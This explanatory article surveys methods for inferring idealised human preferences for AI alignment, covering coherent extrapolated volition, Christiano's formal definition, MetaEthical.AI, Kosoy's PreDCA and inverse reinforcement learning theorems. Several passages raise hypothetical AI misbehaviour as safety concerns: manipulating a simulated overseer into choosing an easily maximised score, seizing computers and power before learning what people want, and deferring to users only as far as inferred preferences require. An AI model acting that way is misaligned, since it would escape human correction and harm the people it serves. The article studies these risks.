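# Inferring idealised human preferences for AI alignment: methods, feasibility and computing cost

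## What idealised preferences are, and what inferring them involves

Idealised preferences are what a person would want with full information, more time to think and more self-knowledge. The idea comes from moral philosophy, where several theories use it to define what is good for someone. In AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend, some proposals would have a very capable AI act on people's idealised preferences. Its builders would specify a procedure for finding out what people would want, rather than a list of values, and the result would be the AI's goal. This approach is called indirect normativity. Its best-known form is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky set out in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). Under CEV, the AI acts on the idealised wishes that humanity would agree on.

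### Decision and volition

Yudkowsky begins with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes, A or B. Fred guesses A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in B. Fred's decision is to ask for box A, but there is a sense in which he still wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls this his "volition". A helper who knows where the diamond is and gives Fred box A has done what he asked without helping him.

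We can describe Fred's mistake in several ways. He would have been happier with box B. He will predictably wish he had picked it. He wanted the box with the diamond all along, and only guessed that it was A. If he had known where the diamond was, he would have chosen B. In this case the descriptions all favour B, so a helper can rely on any of them. In harder cases they can conflict. For example, someone who would choose to learn a painful truth might be happier never hearing it. CEV builds mainly on what the better-informed person would choose, though many of Yudkowsky's examples also use predicted regret.

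Extrapolation is the step from what Fred wants now to what he would want under better conditions. In the diamond case, the step is so short that it is easy to miss. Yudkowsky then imagines Fred as a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of computers, and asks what code he would want in a safe AI. Fred would need years of education before he could answer, and slightly different histories would probably lead him to write different programs. But some of his wishes can be extrapolated without that education. He would not want anyone to build a machine that fills the solar system with paperclips, even though he does not know what a solar system or a paperclip is.

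A person's volition is not directly observable, as Yudkowsky points out, so someone has to define the procedure that extracts it. Calling a procedure "volition-extrapolating" does not guarantee that its output reflects what the person would want. A researcher who predicts what someone will buy can check the prediction against what they buy. But nobody can observe what that person would want after fifty years of study, so outside the easy cases there is no observed answer to check an extrapolation against.

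### The clauses of CEV

Yudkowsky describes coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), in what he calls poetic terms, as what we would wish for if we knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people we would like to be, and had grown up farther together. Each condition changes a different aspect of the modelled person.

Knowing more means having the facts right, as in the example of Fred and the boxes. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* gives a more everyday example, in which a friend asks you for orange juice but the refrigerator has only lemonade. You bring the lemonade because your friend would ask for it if they saw what was there.

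Thinking faster gives the person more time to think. For example, someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate arrangement of ropes and sticks might, after another week's thought, find and prefer a way that uses three ropes and a teddy bear. Yudkowsky extends this idea to thinking better, even with more neurons, and concedes that the present person may then find the result harder to understand.

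The clause about being more the people we wished we were concerns motives. In Yudkowsky's story, Fred decides to kill Steve and explains that Steve hurts people and has to be stopped. A look inside Fred's mind shows that he hates Steve and that the explanation is a rationalisation. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. With less hatred in the model, Fred rejects the plan, so his volition does not include it. Fred's words and his intended action would both mislead someone trying to infer his volition, and no current instrument provides the view of his mind needed to correct the error.

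If people are to have grown up farther together, an extrapolation has to model them arguing with and influencing one another. It should not produce the person you would become if you made every decision alone. Yudkowsky grants that social interaction is probably intractable to predict exactly, and adds that the same is true of a single individual.

The remaining clauses restrict the output to matters on which the extrapolations converge and people's wishes cohere, which involves weighing how strongly people feel as well as how many agree. They also let people's own wishes govern the method. The procedure first determines whether Fred would want a given desire of his, such as the hatred, to count at all, and then determines what he would want from an AI.

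Three quantities describe how well an extrapolation has gone. Yudkowsky calls them ad hoc and expected to replace them.

- Spread is unpredictability. If the best available forecast gives Fred a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, his volition about bananas has spread. It can come from quantum chance, from missing facts or from calculations too long to finish. Better data and more computing would shrink only the part that comes from ignorance.
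- Muddle is self-contradiction. Fred would not want the banana if he got it, and would complain indignantly if he didn't.
- Distance is how hard it would be to explain the volition to the present person, and how shaky the steps were that led to it. Box B is a short distance away, since Fred agrees as soon as he hears where the diamond is. Sparing Steve is at medium distance. A far-future self that prizes cheesecake for reasons no one alive could grasp is at long distance.

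If spread and muddle grow too large, the AI is supposed to leave the question open, call a programmer or shut down rather than guess. An attempt at CEV could therefore end without an answer, which Yudkowsky considers the safe outcome if humanity's volition proves too chaotic to extrapolate.

### Informed desire in philosophy

Philosophers defined a person's good in terms of informed desire well before 2004. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, traces this idea from John Stuart Mill, who held that the better of two pleasures is the one preferred by people acquainted with both, through Henry Sidgwick to Richard Brandt's 1979 book and Peter Railton's work in the 1980s. Actual desires can miss what is good for a person, and informed desires seem to do better. For example, a woman may long to marry her high-school sweetheart but be miserable with him, and someone who has never tasted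 pineapple may not want it but would love it. Lewis (1999), in *Dispositional theories of value*, a reprint of a 1989 essay, gives a schematic version: a thing counts as a value exactly when we would tend to value it under ideal conditions. He then lists the questions this leaves open, including which conditions are ideal and who "we" are, and any attempt to compute our values this way has to answer both.

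The conditions for idealisation are hard to specify. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, builds the definition up step by step. "Good for me is what I desire" fails when I desire a drug without knowing its long-term effects. So one adds information about the drug, then the capacity to understand the information, then experience of the other lives open to me, then competence at choosing means to my ends. After these additions, the idealised person may be very different from me. If I am an uneducated labourer and my informed self has discovered the joy of proving theorems, his wish for a hard mathematical problem is little guide to what is good for me.

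Railton revised the account to ask what the informed self would want the actual self to want, given the actual self's situation. Shemmer replies that the informed self must also wish the actual self well, which being informed does not ensure. Requiring goodwill makes the definition of a person's good circular, because goodwill already involves the notion of that person's good. Shemmer also accepts the objection that nobody could be fully informed, because that would require knowing from the inside how every possible life feels, and nobody can occupy conflicting points of view at once.

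That last objection is the most serious one for inferring idealised preferences, because no brain scan can recover the wishes of a person who could not exist. A workable method has to choose a limited idealisation, specifying which facts the person learns, in what order, and how much time they have to think. Different choices may give different answers.

Sobel's defence of idealising offers some guidance on the choice. He compares idealising to a careful ice-cream tasting, in which the taster has a clean palate and tries the flavours in varying orders, so that their preference responds to what each flavour is really like. On this view, a change to a person is an improvement when it gives them a more accurate grasp of their options. Knowing more fits this description fairly well, but reducing Fred's hatred fits it less clearly, since Fred could hate Steve without being mistaken about what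 killing him would be like.

### Four steps and two kinds of data

Vallinder, in *Preferences*, the outline of a thesis on full-information theories and superintelligent machines, divides the problem into determining what people prefer now, extrapolating to what they would prefer with full information, and aggregating the results where people still differ. The work of determining present preferences has two parts that fail for different reasons, so it helps to count four steps:

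1. Collect data about a person.
2. Build a model from the data that separates the person's preferences from their mistakes.
3. Extrapolate, by changing the model's information, time to think or self-knowledge and working out what it would then prefer.
4. Combine the results across people.

The modelling step requires more than predicting behaviour. The best predictor of Fred's behaviour predicts that he asks for box A, but the modelling step must also identify that choice as a mistake and his desire for the diamond as a preference. Yudkowsky argued more generally, in a 2022 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), that people who rate an AI's outputs make systematic errors, and that the theory that best predicts their ratings also predicts those errors.

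Researchers usually write the preference part as a utility function, a rule that gives higher numbers to outcomes the person prefers. If Fred's function gives 10 to having the diamond and 0 to having an empty box, his request for A reflects a false belief combined with an ordinary preference. Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns by trial and error, instead uses a reward function, which scores states or actions step by step. The system tries to maximise the total over time. Besides scoring what Fred ends up with, as a utility function might, a reward function could also take off a point for every minute he spends opening boxes.

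Real people may fit neither form. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* describes someone who prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. A utility function *u* for this person would need *u*(onions) > *u*(pineapple) > *u*(mushrooms) > *u*(onions), which is impossible because no number is greater than itself. One could still help this person, for instance by offering all three toppings at once, by measuring which slice they enjoy most, or by pointing out the circle and asking again. These remedies may lead to different pizzas. Yudkowsky conceded in 2004 that human psychology "doesn't run on utility functions", so writing preferences down in this form introduces some error from the start.

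Yudkowsky names two possible inputs, a complete readout of a person's brain state or an approximate model of their mind, which correspond to two families of methods. The first measures the brain itself, and its most ambitious version would copy a particular brain into a computer and run it. The second fits a model to what people say, choose and do. Brain data might show the hatred behind Fred's plan, if anyone knew how to read it. Words and choices are far easier to gather, but in Fred's case they would reflect his rationalisation.

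Both families need computation, which is measured in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, and FLOP/s is the number of such operations per second. A machine that runs at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s does 3.6 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP in an hour. The distinction matters because extrapolation takes simulated time. Yudkowsky says the method approximates operations such as inserting new knowledge into a mind, having it sit and think for a year, and seeing what it believes after growing up for fifty years. If a model of one person needs *F* FLOP/s to run at the speed of ordinary life, a fifty-year run, or about 1.6 × 10<sup>9</sup> seconds, takes 1.6 × 10<sup>9</sup> × *F* FLOP. One run for each of eight billion people takes about 1.3 × 10<sup>19</sup> × *F* FLOP. A faster machine finishes sooner but does the same total work. Measuring spread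 would take more than one run per person.

Yudkowsky did not think CEV would need that much detail. He argued that perfect simulation of a person is impossible in any case, and that many individual details would only add spread to the result or average out across the population. For example, an approximate extrapolation might give 99% confidence that between 78% and 82% of people would agree on some proposition. That might be enough to settle what humanity wants on the point, even if any one person's view remained quite uncertain. The argument reduces the detail needed for a collective answer, but not for inferring a particular person's idealised preferences. Yudkowsky also did not show that the errors would cancel, and he worried that a ban on simulations detailed enough to be conscious might systematically bias the result.

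### Not a goal for the first advanced AI

In the later restatement on Arbital, CEV is a goal for an extremely advanced AI, to be attempted once its makers are extremely confident that they can align it on complicated targets. The first such system should instead be a "Task AGI", a generally capable AI that carries out some limited job. CEV is a harder target because it sets an open-ended mission that the AI pursues on its own, which is harder to make safe; because it is recursive, since the procedure may rewrite itself; and because phrases like "know more" carry value judgements that the AI would first have to learn to interpret as people mean them. Yudkowsky, who proposed CEV, wrote in a 2022 essay for MIRI that the dataset, the learning algorithm and the thing to be learned were all far out of reach for a first try. He gave no estimate of the data or computing required. In a note added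 to the Arbital page in 2023, he doubted that humans at their present level of intelligence should try to implement CEV at all, even with a long time to deliberate.

Yudkowsky still regards extrapolated volition as an ideal. *Aligned to whom?*, on the If Anyone Builds It site, an online supplement to his 2025 book with Nate Soares, recommends extrapolating the volition of all living humans. He and Soares defend that extrapolation base, the set of beings whose preferences count, as the obvious default on which people who disagree could settle. They also call the subject mostly a distraction for now, because nobody can yet aim an AI precisely at any goal.

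## Formal proposals that start from a model of a brain

Yudkowsky described CEV in ordinary language and did not say how a machine would compute it. Since 2012 a few researchers have tried to define people's idealised preferences in mathematics or code, precisely enough that a computer with unlimited computing power could work them out. They start from a model of a brain, or from a physical description of a world containing people, and mostly ignore how much computation this would take. They want to give an AI a goal stated without vague words. Their critics doubt that any real machine could use such a goal.

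### Christiano's person with an unlimited computer

The starting point, given in Arbital's *Indirect decision theory*, is that the utility of a possible world is how good a person would judge it to be after an idealised process of reflection. In *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano tried to replace "idealised process of reflection" with a definite calculation. He did not think this solved the problem of controlling AI. He claimed only that, to his knowledge, it was the first precise goal that an AI could pursue without caveats and without obviously terrible results.

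He summarised the idea for the discussion forum LessWrong in *Formalizing Value Extrapolation* (2012). You take an emulation of a human, put it in a hypothetical environment with powerful resources, and adopt whatever values it eventually decides on. The definition has four steps:

1. Record one person. The record is a long string of data, such as brain scans or a log of what the person perceived and did.
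2. Define the person as the simplest program that would produce this record, and call it *H*. No algorithm can find the simplest program in every case, but the definition only needs such a program to exist.
3. Connect *H* to an imaginary computer, *T*, with unlimited memory and time. A formal specification of the programming language Python, running with unlimited memory, would be enough.
4. Let *H* use *T* for as long as it takes, then read the output. The output is a number between 0 and 1, and the AI's goal is to make that number as high as possible.

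The AI's actions can affect the number even though it sends *H* no messages. *H* can use *T* to work out what the AI does in our world, and will output a high number if the AI's program leads to good results. One reader worried that the AI could exploit this by behaving in ways that lead the simulated person to choose a number that is easy to maximise. Another replied that the person should avoid running the AI inside *T* until they understand how to do it safely.

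The definition also depends on the record containing enough data to identify the right program. Christiano was not very worried about small errors in the model, because a slightly wrong model of a person will make bad predictions and further observations will rule it out. That seems right for situations like those in the record. But no record includes a person using a computer of unlimited power for centuries, so two programs could match all the data and still behave differently within the first hundred years of reflection.

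Selecting the simplest program creates another difficulty. *Hazards for formal specifications* (Christiano, 2011) had already noted that if the universe follows simple laws, the best short description of a person's behaviour may be a description of the whole universe. Someone would then still have to separate the person from everything else in the program. An agent with far greater resources might also simulate the person during the recording and tamper with what they experience. This could influence which program the definition selects, and therefore the AI's goal.

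### What the simulated person would do

In Christiano's informal example, a person spends a hundred years thinking about what should be done. In the full version, the person also has *T*. Christiano expected them to begin by creating a pleasant place to work and a community to work with, made up of copies of themselves, emulations of other people, or people reconstructed by simulating worlds like Earth. They could then build better tools for thinking, and eventually simulate more exotic minds.

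Readers of *Formalizing Value Extrapolation* found many ways this could go wrong. The person might use the computer to give themselves pleasure and never return to the question. Small differences in early choices about the environment might affect all the later choices and lead to different final values. One reader thought it was far too hard for a single person to set up a productive society of emulations while keeping everyone's values from drifting. Christiano himself added that the person would soon realise they were in a hypothetical situation. He expected his own views about the moral importance of hypothetical people to change if he discovered this about himself.

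The designer also has to decide what to include in the model. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023), a blog post that discusses Christiano's proposal, uses hunger as an example. One reason to leave hunger out is that hungry people think less clearly and are less charitable. One reason to keep it is that our capacity to suffer hunger may be part of what makes us care about other people's suffering. The designer must also choose which person to model and how long to run the simulation. Each of these choices could change the resulting values. Lewis left such choices about ideal conditions open. Anyone who writes the procedure as a program has to make them, but writing the program doesn't reveal which choices are right.

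### Porter's objection

Mitchell Porter, another LessWrong contributor, objected that the plan postpones the problem. In his view, Christiano had found a formal way to hand value extrapolation over to simulated people without saying how they would do it. The plan treats two very hard tasks, copying a researcher's brain and solving the philosophy, as if they were functions that a programmer could call. Porter compared it to building a city on the moon so that its inhabitants could work on global warming. He also objected that nonhuman AI would probably exist before anyone had the hardware and neuroscience for whole brain emulation, a computer model detailed enough to behave as a particular brain would.

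Christiano argued for delegating partly because, if catastrophe threatens, it makes sense to spend our effort on avoiding it and leave as much of the philosophy as we can to someone with more time. His defenders added that nobody needs to emulate a brain first. One could tell an AI on weak hardware to follow the utility function that a certain program would output. The AI would only have to reason about the program's likely output, much as people guess what they will think tomorrow.

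If this reply works, it answers Porter's point about the order of events, but not his complaint that the plan doesn't explain how to extrapolate values. If the simulated thinkers would never agree, or would reach a bad conclusion, the AI's goal would still be precisely defined, but the precision wouldn't make it a better goal. One defender said he would happily switch to a direct approach if someone had one, but he thought the indirect approach was the only viable one so far.

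### Reasoning about a program without running it

Some facts about the result of a huge calculation can be found with little computation, while others seem to require most of the calculation. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* gives a mathematical example. Let *n* be the number of primes below 2 to the power 2<sup>100</sup>. This defines *n* exactly, though nobody could count that far. By the prime number theorem, about one in every 9 × 10<sup>29</sup> numbers in that range is prime, which gives a very good estimate of *n*. But nobody has a practical way to find out whether *n* is odd or even.

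Christiano relied on facts of this kind, which take little computation to establish. An AI may be unable to calculate the number that *H* would output, but it can have good reasons to think that torturing people would lower it. If the AI can follow any reasoning that we can, it will avoid whatever we would expect *H* to condemn.

A reader of *Formalizing Value Extrapolation* tested this argument by changing the definition slightly. Suppose the designers give the AI only a cryptographic hash of the brain data, a short code that is easy to compute from the data but practically impossible to reverse. The definition of *H* now begins with a search through all possible data for the set that matches the code. With a long enough code, this picks out the same person as before, and we can still be confident that this person would condemn torture. But an AI that has only the formal definition cannot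 work that out unless it can break the code. So a definition can determine the right answer without giving the AI any way to find it, even when people know roughly what the answer is.

Christiano replied that the AI could use our knowledge, since it would notice that humans are good at predicting one another and could copy our models or ask us. The reader doubted this too. To copy a human's way of predicting people, the AI would first need a usable model of a human. The reader thought it implausible that the AI could get one from raw brain data with a realistic amount of computing, even if it started with about enough for an ordinary brain emulation. If the AI asked us questions instead, we would have to answer in terms of its formal goal, and we don't know how to formalise a word like "torture".

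The AI systems of 2026 learn a great deal about people from text, which makes part of this objection weaker than it was in 2012. Such a system would not have to discover from brain scans that people hate torture. It would still need to connect what it has learned about people to the abstract program *H*, and use that as evidence about what *H* will output.

Arguments about what an agent would do may take less computing than simulating the agent. *Acausal normalcy*, an essay about bargaining between agents that have no direct contact, points out that if two agents simulate each other, each simulation contains another one, and the process never ends. The agents can avoid this, and use much less computing, by writing arguments or proofs about each other. However, these agents can design their arguments to confirm each other, whereas we have no ready-made proof of what a human brain would conclude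 after a thousand years.

The idealised preferences that are easiest to reason about, such as Fred's wish for box B, are also the ones for which we least need an elaborate method. If the answer depends on a long chain of arguments, or on which new ideas someone happens to think of first, the AI may have to do something close to the full calculation. Another reader feared that it would then use up the universe to get the answer. Even if it didn't go that far, it would again need the computing power for long simulated reflection, and avoiding that was much of the appeal of reasoning about the program.

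The AI might also do great harm while it is still unsure of the answer. More computers and more power would help it towards almost any goal, so it might start by taking them, before it learned that the simulated person disapproves. Others in the discussion thought an AI capable of taking over the world could also work out that it should do so without destroying anything. One of them was more worried that the AI would fail to do anything at all on realistic hardware.

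Christiano later said the basic concern with his 2012 definition was that an AI able to gain power might not be able to reason about such an abstract goal. He has since sketched a version based on people living in the real world under an AI's protection. They can gradually pass the decision to later people who have had more time to learn and think, so the AI has to predict only what people much like us would say about their own future. This should be easier, but Christiano noted that people who grow wiser may realise that something in their own past was a mistake. They have a reason not to report it if the AI would then choose a different past in which they never exist.

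### MetaEthical.AI

Porter instead wanted researchers to find out how humans actually make choices, improve that decision procedure by its own standards, and give the result to an AI. As a simpler case, he imagined an AI that serves the roundworm *C. elegans*. Its makers would work out the worm's utility function or decision procedure, decide how to combine those of many worms, and then build the AI. He agreed that the human case would be far harder, but saw no reason why it should need simulated philosophers.

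June Ku's MetaEthical.AI, released in 2019, is close to this plan. Ku wrote it as a program in setlX, a programming language built on set theory, with philosophical comments throughout. The program's input is a full description of how the world works in fine causal detail, including the brains of the adults who live there, and its output is a utility function for an AI. Ku assumes unlimited computing power. She compares the project to AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that researchers use as a standard even though no computer can run it.

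The program first matches each brain to a decision algorithm, which describes the brain in terms of beliefs, preferences and rules for choosing. The algorithm has to mirror the brain's causal structure, so that its steps correspond to real processes. Among algorithms that do this, the program looks for one that compresses the person's behaviour well and makes the person come out as coherent and rational as possible. Philosophers call this last requirement charity. Without it, the program might infer that Fred simply likes asking for box A, because that could be the shortest description of his behaviour.

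Next, the program works out what the beliefs and preferences are about. Ku starts with sensory states, which refer only to their own occurrence, and builds everything else from logical and causal combinations of them. A belief about a diamond might be interpreted as a belief about whatever causes certain sensations. A critic replied that the brain alone may not determine what a desire is for. A thermostat's switch can turn on a heater or an air conditioner, so you have to see what it is wired to before you can say what the thermostat is for. Ku answered that people refer to outside things by reasoning about the causes of their sensations, and that this reasoning shows up in how the brain works.

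The extrapolation uses a person's higher-order standards, which are their standards for what to value and how to decide. Fred's belief that hatred never justifies killing is one such standard. Ku's program gives more weight to the possible continuations of Fred's thinking that better satisfy his own standards. It gives less weight to continuations that change him for reasons unrelated to those standards, such as noise, bias or mere association. It then combines the resulting values of different people into one ordering of outcomes.

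Ku prefers her method to Christiano's because his simulates the whole person, biases included. His simulated thinkers might grow wiser, but they might also keep their moral blind spots or slowly go mad in such strange surroundings. Her program is meant to follow only the reasoning that the person's own standards support. One reader saw an advantage in Christiano's definition because it makes fewer assumptions about the nature of ethics, and he found Ku's assumptions unconvincing. Another asked how the program could distinguish a distortion from a genuine value, since the same tendency may be a bias in one person and a taste in another. Ku answered that a change counts as a distortion if it does not come from satisfying the person's higher-order standards. The program therefore depends on people having such standards, and on the standards being definite enough to find. If Fred's standards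 conflict, or if he has never formed any on some matter, it is hard to see what would make one continuation better than another.

Ku acknowledges that the program is far from practical use. As far as she knows, the only part that no computer could calculate is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given result, and she would replace that with an approximation. The rest should be computable in principle, though she says its complexity may be "super-duper exponentially exponential". At one stage, about 42% of the procedures had an automated test. These were generally the easier functions, with simple test cases, because code for an infinitely powerful computer is hard to test on an ordinary one. She expected the remaining bugs to be fairly minor. But nobody has run the program on a brain, even a worm's, so there is no evidence yet that it would find values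 a person would recognise as their own.

### Kosoy's search for agents in a physical world

Ku's program is given the locations of the brains, but Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of intelligent agents, wants an AI to find the people itself, starting from a hypothesis about the physical universe. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, by Kosoy and Appel, develops a theory in which each hypothesis covers both physical states and computations. A mathematical operation called the bridge transform then determines, roughly, which computations the physical universe is carrying out. If a human mind is one of those computations, the AI can try to work out that mind's utility function.

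Kosoy answers that question with a measure of how good a program is at pursuing a goal. Take a candidate utility function *U*, and choose a policy at random, where a policy is a complete rule for what to do in every situation. Let *P*(*U*) be the probability that the random policy does at least as well by *U* as the program does. If *P*(*U*) is tiny, the program is unusually good at achieving *U*, which is evidence that *U* is its goal. Simpler goals also get more credit. If *K*(*U*) is the number of bits needed to describe *U*, the score is

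2<sup>−*K*(*U*)</sup> / *P*(*U*).

Suppose all policies are equally likely, and only one in 1,024 is as good at getting food as the program is. If the goal of getting food takes 6 bits to describe, its score is 2<sup>10</sup> / 2<sup>6</sup>, or 16. If half of all policies are as good at keeping moving as the program is, and that goal takes 2 bits to describe, its score is 2 / 2<sup>2</sup>, or 0.5. Getting food scores higher, so under this measure it is the program's goal.

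A reader of the proposal noticed a problem with long records. One possible goal is to do exactly what this program does. With 20 choices, only one policy in 2<sup>20</sup> achieves that, and if it takes 18 bits to describe the program, this copying goal scores 2<sup>2</sup>, or 4, which is still less than the food goal. But if the program makes 40 choices, and one policy in 2<sup>20</sup> does as well at getting food, the food goal scores 2<sup>14</sup> and the copying goal scores 2<sup>22</sup>. With enough data, the method would assign a person the goal of acting exactly as they do, mistakes included. The problem goes away if the method treats shorter policies as more likely than longer ones. The program's own policy then has a probability of about 2<sup>−18</sup>, and the copying goal cannot score much above 1 however long the record is. The result therefore depends heavily on an assumption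 about which policies are likely, which the data do not supply.

Kosoy built this measure into a protocol called Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance (PreDCA). The AI considers many hypotheses about the universe and, in each one, looks for its precursors, which are agents that could have prevented it from existing. Its programmers are precursors because they could have chosen not to build it. If a precursor is clearly not a human, an animal or an earlier AI, the AI rejects the hypothesis, because it probably describes a simulation that another intelligence set up to manipulate the AI. In the remaining hypotheses, the AI decides which precursors are human and acts on a combination of their utility functions.

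One advantage is that the AI gains nothing by changing people to make them easier to please, because it looks for the utility functions of the people who came before it. Anyone whose existence depends on the AI's actions does not count as a precursor. However, once the AI is confident that it has found the right people and the right utility functions, it will defer to its users only as far as those functions require. Kosoy lists this among the protocol's weaknesses, along with possible gaps in the definition of a precursor and the lack of a concrete plan for telling humans from other agents.

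PreDCA also has no separate stage of reflection. It assumes that a person pursues goals imperfectly, and tries to infer those goals from their behaviour. That would deal with Fred and the boxes. For someone who has not yet thought about a question, the protocol works only if their present utility function already includes a wish to settle it by further thought. *A short critique of Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA* accepts that users would care about leaving decisions to future humanity, but argues that the protocol would still lock in parts of the future in subtler ways. According to the critique, Kosoy thinks that some lock-in is unavoidable and wants to find the best version of it.

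*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (Kosoy, 2023) renamed the protocol Physicalist Superimitation and described it as hypothesised. Kosoy was fairly optimistic that her research programme would lead to a solution, but said that most of the work was still ahead and might not be finished in time. She wanted theorems showing how much data an AI needs to learn something, partly to check that it could learn human values in a practical amount of time. The known methods that learn efficiently assume that every mistake is reversible, but some mistakes, such as falling off a cliff, are not. Without that assumption, even getting close to the best policy is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly in every case. A later note to the paper reported that there were still more open problems than researchers to work on them.

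In a discussion under *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy agreed with a reader that one of her conjectures about utility functions and optimal policies was false as stated. An agent's policy can remain optimal if you change how much the agent values the results of an action it never takes. So even perfect knowledge of how someone would act may not reveal how much they value the options they always reject. An AI acting for them might have to choose between those options.

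### Could the calculation harm someone?

Simulations detailed enough to be conscious, which Yudkowsky considered banning, might also be able to suffer. This problem is more serious for Christiano's definition, in which one person thinks for an extremely long time in a world that may be filled with other people.

A reader of *Formalizing Value Extrapolation* asked Christiano to imagine being kidnapped, locked in a box, and told to spend the rest of his life on a moral question. He might become resentful or mentally ill, and might give the wrong answer out of spite. A simulation that starts from a snapshot of his brain would feel the same way. The designers can't easily remove the parts of the brain that produce boredom and resentment, and entertainment might distract him or change his values. If the simulation stops as soon as he finds the answer, he may spend his time thinking about his death.

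Christiano answered that the person would have unlimited computing power and could make themselves very comfortable, with plenty of company. That would help with loneliness and boredom, but not help the people *H* might create. To find companions by simulating worlds like Earth, *H* would also have to simulate wars, famines and disease, and one reader thought no moral person would do it.

The other answer is that nobody has to run the simulation. If *H* exists only in a mathematical definition and the AI reasons about it from outside, it seems that nobody suffers, just as predicting that a friend would hate prison doesn't hurt the friend. But this answer holds only if rough reasoning is enough. The more closely the AI has to follow the person's thoughts to find out what they would conclude, the more its reasoning resembles a simulation, and nobody knows at what point it would involve someone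 who can suffer. The same question arises many times over in Ku's method, because it compares many continuations of each brain.

Simulating people could also lead an AI to neglect everyone outside the simulation. If each simulated person counts as much as anyone else, and there are far more of them, the AI might find it more efficient to serve them. The simulated people might also conclude that they should care mainly about themselves, and define the AI's goal accordingly. Christiano's later version is meant to avoid this by making everyone the AI consults as similar as possible to the people who will really exist. Ideally, none of them could tell from their surroundings that they were hypothetical.

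The monotonicity principle in Kosoy's theory prevents an agent from preferring, other things being equal, that a computation not run. Many people would have that preference if the computation were a mind in pain. Kosoy has called this apparent conflict with human preferences the strongest objection to her formalism, and says that every solution she knows requires accepting something philosophically strange.

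## What theorems say about recovering preferences from behaviour

Kosoy's protocol, like any method that works from words and choices, has to infer what people want from what they do. Machine learning researchers study a simpler version of this problem called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), in which they estimate the reward function that an agent's observed behaviour serves. The theorems about IRL concern a person's present preferences, before any extrapolation. They show that we cannot determine what someone wants from behaviour alone, however much of it we observe. We also need assumptions about how people make mistakes, and small errors in some of these assumptions can lead to large errors in the inferred preferences. Other theorems concern how much computation or communication the task would take.

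### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward

Suppose Fred takes cake over salad every time he has the choice. The obvious explanation is that he prefers cake and chooses what he prefers. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Mindermann and Armstrong, 2018) divides such explanations into a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns the reward function into a policy, or rule for acting. Any skill, bias or confusion belongs to the planner. We can observe the policy, but we have to infer the planner and the reward function.

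At least three explanations fit Fred's behaviour:

| Explanation | How Fred chooses | Reward for cake | Reward for salad | What a helper should serve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximiser | Takes the option with the higher reward | 1 | 0 | Cake |
| Minimiser | Takes the option with the lower reward | −1 | 0 | Salad |
| Fixed habit | Takes cake whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | Either |

All three predict that Fred will take the cake, so watching him for another ten years would not help us choose between them. The minimiser is less absurd than it seems, because we sometimes think that people act against their own preferences. For example, a smoker who accepts every cigarette may sincerely wish that he didn't.

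The general theorem has a short proof. For any policy and any reward function, one can define a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces that policy. Every reward function is therefore compatible with every possible pattern of behaviour. Mindermann and Armstrong assume that the observer already knows the whole policy, including what the person would do in situations that never arise. So even an observer who could predict Fred's behaviour perfectly could not determine his preferences from it alone.

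IRL has milder ambiguities too. Doubling every reward, or adding the same amount to each, doesn't change which option is better. Some reward functions imply the same behaviour in one environment but different behaviour in another, and we can tell them apart by watching a perfectly rational agent in enough environments. But if we don't know how rational the agent is, watching it in more environments may not help.

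A helper who knows nothing about the planner cannot be sure of doing well. Suppose rewards range from −1 to 1. If Fred gives one food 1 and the other −1, serving him the wrong one loses 2 points, the worst possible loss. A helper who always serves cake might lose all 2 points, while one who tosses a coin loses 1 on average, whichever food Fred prefers. Mindermann and Armstrong apply a theorem by Everitt and colleagues which shows more generally that, for every policy the helper could follow, some reward function makes the loss at least half the worst possible loss. They compare the problem to David Hume's argument that we cannot derive what ought to be from what is without a further assumption.

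### Why preferring simple explanations does not help

When two theories fit the data equally well, scientists usually prefer the simpler one, but this preference does not rule out the minimiser. Mindermann and Armstrong measure an explanation's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. They prove that several useless explanations of a person are about as simple as any explanation can be.

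The proof compares explanations with the policy itself. If you have a program for a planner and a reward function, you can get the policy by applying the planner to the reward function, which takes only a few more lines of code. So no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. But if you have a program for the policy, a few more lines also turn it into an explanation:

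- The person follows the policy out of habit, and every reward is 0.
- The person gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever the policy does, gets 0 for anything else, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The person gets −1 for doing what the policy does, and always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Suppose the shortest program for everything Fred would ever do is a million bits long, and each of these extra pieces of code takes at most 500 bits. Then any explanation of Fred takes at least 999,500 bits, and the habit explanation takes at most 1,000,500. The habit explanation doesn't need a long list of habits, even if Fred really desires cake. If that desire makes his behaviour easier to describe, the shortest program for his behaviour already uses it, and the habit explanation can include the same program while assigning him no desires.

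One explanation of Fred's behaviour is that he is rewarded for doing whatever he does, so he never makes a mistake. This is the copying goal that also caused trouble for Kosoy's measure.

Simplicity also fails to distinguish a reward function from its opposite. If we take a sensible explanation of Fred, reverse the sign of every reward, and have the planner reverse the signs again before using them, the new explanation predicts the same behaviour and the program is only slightly longer. An AI that chose the reversed explanation would work against everything Fred wants.

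This proof does not quite show that simplicity favours the wrong answer. Someone who reasons by simplicity usually halves the weight of an explanation for each extra bit, so if the sensible explanation were even 20 bits shorter than its rivals, it would outweigh each of them by about a million to one. Mindermann and Armstrong conjecture that it is longer. Proving this would require a formal definition of a sensible explanation, and finding one would come close to solving the whole problem.

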